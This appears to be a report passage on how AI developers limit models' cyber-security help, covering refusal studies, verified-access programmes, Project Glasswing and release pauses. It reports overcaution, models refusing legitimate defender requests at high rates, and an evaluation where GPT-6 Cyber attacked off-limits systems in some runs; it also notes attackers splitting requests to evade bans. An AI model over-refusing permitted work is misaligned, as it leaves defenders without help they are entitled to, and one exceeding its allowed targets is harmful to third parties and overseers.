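Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. In Campbell and colleagues' data, such words explain only a few of the refusals, although the paper concludes that vocabulary drives them. The percentages imply that about 118 requests contained such words and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 refusals were of requests without any of the words. A program predicted refusals much better from a numerical summary of a request's whole text than from attack words and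 claims of permission alone.

Students who mentioned having permission got more refusals than those who didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Perhaps the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers use them too. When the researchers removed the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. However, their description suggests that they resubmitted only the requests that the models had refused. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of those requests might have succeeded if resubmitted unchanged.

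The paper reports a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of permission. The published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests, so roughly five were refused.

The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Defenders were still complaining in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were experiencing high refusal rates with the leading models. That month OpenAI published its own test, using requests for advanced work such as combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

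| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved defenders (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved attack testers (Daybreak Red) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved attack testers (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

The 1.5% figure shows how little a professional penetration tester can do with an ordinary account. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol turns away nearly all defenders, because OpenAI chose requests that resemble attacks. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters that screen requests, but this barely changed the result, so most of these refusals must come from the model's own training. That is why OpenAI trained a different model for this work.

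When a model refuses a request, a person loses some time but can rephrase it, use another model or do the work by hand. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with chatbots met at least one refusal. An agent that responds to break-ins overnight may have nobody to rephrase its requests. Campbell and colleagues, who did not test such an agent, warn that it could fail unnoticed and leave the system exposed.

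### Blocking some requests for everyone

The simplest policy is to refuse certain requests no matter who sends them. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic's most capable models automatically block requests to, for example, develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Even verified security professionals may not use Claude for extortion, mass destruction of data, or flooding a service with traffic until it fails.

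These bans hinder defenders little, because few of them need working ransomware. Deciding how far the bans should extend is difficult. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that bans on broad topics block legitimate defenders and still fail when an attacker disguises a request or splits it into harmless-looking parts.

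One proposal is to judge a request by what the answer would contain rather than by what the user claims to intend. A company would consider how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do and how technically complex the help is. It would weigh these against the value to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing.

By this standard, a model should usually help check whether a known flaw affects Brackwell's server, because the check is routine for defenders and only a small step in an attack. The standard gives a less clear answer for a working exploit, which may be very useful to both defenders and attackers. The company must also decide how many defenders it is willing to inconvenience to hinder one attacker.

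### Checking who is asking

For requests that remain ambiguous, companies have begun to verify the user. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company rebuilt in October 2026, has three levels of access for paying customers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
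| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic says it wants to let professionals do advanced security work with fewer interruptions. People doing everyday work, such as reviewing their own code or fixing known flaws, don't need to apply for approval. The company warns that approved users may still get refusals for work their level allows.

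OpenAI introduced a similar programme in February 2026 and later reorganised it into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, so it can safely give more help to people it has identified. OpenAI also says that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wants to use objective, largely automatic criteria instead.

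OpenAI writes its own objective criteria for access, and it has also kept some access decisions for itself. When it released GPT-6 Cyber in November, it initially gave access only to a select group of Daybreak Red customers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

Even if a user is verified and honest, their agent may attack systems it has no permission to attack. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber by giving it a hard task in an environment with other systems that were easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that the model attacked one of those systems in 0.07% of runs, and in none when it was also given safety instructions. Its predecessor did so in 5.51% of runs.

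### Who gets left out, and what the others reveal

Anthropic's programme is hardest for small firms and independent testers to use. A freelance penetration tester can apply as an individual only for Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing. To get Red Team Access, a small firm with neither a recognised accreditation nor public credit for finding a flaw must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work.

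Approval normally covers only the applicant's own systems, so the contractor who looks after Brackwell's server would need a second approval to do this work for a client. The rule makes sense, because someone posing as a contractor could otherwise name any company as a client. But small firms are the most likely to rely on contractors for security.

Applicants have to reveal a lot about themselves. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must confirm they do background checks, and some must supply a redacted test report. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI checks a government ID through the identity company Persona and also considers signs of trustworthiness such as the condition of the user's device.

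Anthropic also keeps data from users in the programme to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. OpenAI limits access when it can't see how a customer uses the model. Both policies help the companies catch impostors, but a penetration tester's conversations may describe security flaws that a client hasn't fixed. An intruder who stole those records could use them to break into the clients' systems.

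At the highest level, Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government. This may reassure an American electricity company, but a foreign one might hesitate to tell the US government which of its own systems it wants to test with practice attacks.

### A head start for selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. It gave access to 11 large companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and that such abilities would soon spread. The company wanted defenders to use them first. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million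 to groups that protect open-source software.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Other companies have also released models to defenders first, including Google with Gemini 4 Argon in September.

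By June the programme had about 200 members, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Brackwell would never qualify, although it benefits when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows. The company that makes Brackwell's obscure booking software may not qualify either, and no partner has much reason to examine it.

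Anthropic chose the programme's partners and at first restricted what they could tell others. In May it changed the rules to let them share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public (Quartz, 2026). Before then, a company outside the programme might have had to wait for a warning that a partner already had.

The government can also override a company's choices. In 2026 the United States issued an export control directive that suspended all access to two of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defenders who relied on either model would have needed a substitute.

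### Holding a model back until the filters improve

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the broader aim was to ensure that safety measures keep up with the pace of development.

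ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) makes clear that the six-week delay concerns training. The pause on releases is a separate decision, though Johnson's article treats the two as one. The pause depends on the quality of the filters, so it could last longer or shorter than six weeks.

A pause is fairer than verification in one respect, because it denies the model to freelance testers and to rivals with better paperwork alike. But it also withholds the model from everyone who wants it for medicine, teaching or ordinary programming, because of the risk that others will misuse it for cyber attacks or in other ways.

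Anthropic sets the standard for its filters, tests them and decides when they are good enough, while facing pressure to sell its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on news of the pause, although Amodei called such delays costly. Investors may have thought the pause would help the company's reputation, or expected it to be short. Nolan adds that people concerned about AI safety were increasingly criticizing Anthropic when it announced the pause.

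Amodei has suggested a different arrangement for training, in which a new law could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. An outside body could apply the same rule to every American company, but it would have no power over a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model.

### Can attackers just go elsewhere?

Critics argue that all these restrictions hinder the people who obey them. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". ArmorCode has verified access to Claude and sells security products, so it benefits from presenting that access as valuable. But others without that interest have also described attackers using powerful AI without waiting for permission.

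The attackers that the NCSC described in autumn 2026 used open-weight models or resold access, mostly to exploit old weaknesses. They didn't need the strongest models, so restricting Mythos could not have prevented those attacks. Refusing to help the owners of the affected servers might have made the attacks worse.

Attackers can also use commercial models through stolen accounts. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole a victim's access key for an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief gets whatever access the victim had, so verification makes some accounts much more valuable to steal. In response, OpenAI has required individual members to use a physical security key since September 2026. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their access keys at least every seven days, and plans to stop accepting long-lived keys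 on 15 December. With keys replaced weekly, attackers can't run a three-week campaign unless they can also steal the replacements.

Some evidence suggests that restrictions work. The criminal behind GTG-50020 never gained access to the unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic has found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues also suggests that ordinary safeguards hold back beginners.

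None of these restrictions can permanently keep attackers from getting a capability. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. With open-weight models only about four months behind, restricting a model realistically gives defenders a head start of a few months to a year.

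The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can repair software. If they know of 10,000 serious flaws and can fix 1,000 a month, a four-month head start leaves 6,000 unrepaired. Fixing 2,000 a month would leave only 2,000, the same number as an eight-month head start at the original pace. Anthropic says the main obstacle is now confirming, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them, so more support for the people who maintain software could help as much as a longer delay.

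The strongest evidence that defenders use this time well is about finding flaws. Project Glasswing's early partners found more than 10,000 flaws within about two months. There is less evidence about repairs. In one example, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Riley reports that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them.

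But a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can turn it into an exploit, as the automated system that Google discovered did. A head start therefore helps most with software that updates itself. If Brackwell is slow to install a fix for a flaw that no criminal would otherwise have found, the head start could leave the firm worse off for a while.

Nobody has measured how many attacks the restrictions have prevented, or how many succeeded because a model refused to help a defender. A restriction is easiest to justify while the restricted model can do something that open-weight models can't. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, the restriction wastes defenders' time and barely slows attackers, so companies should review each restriction as open-weight models improve.
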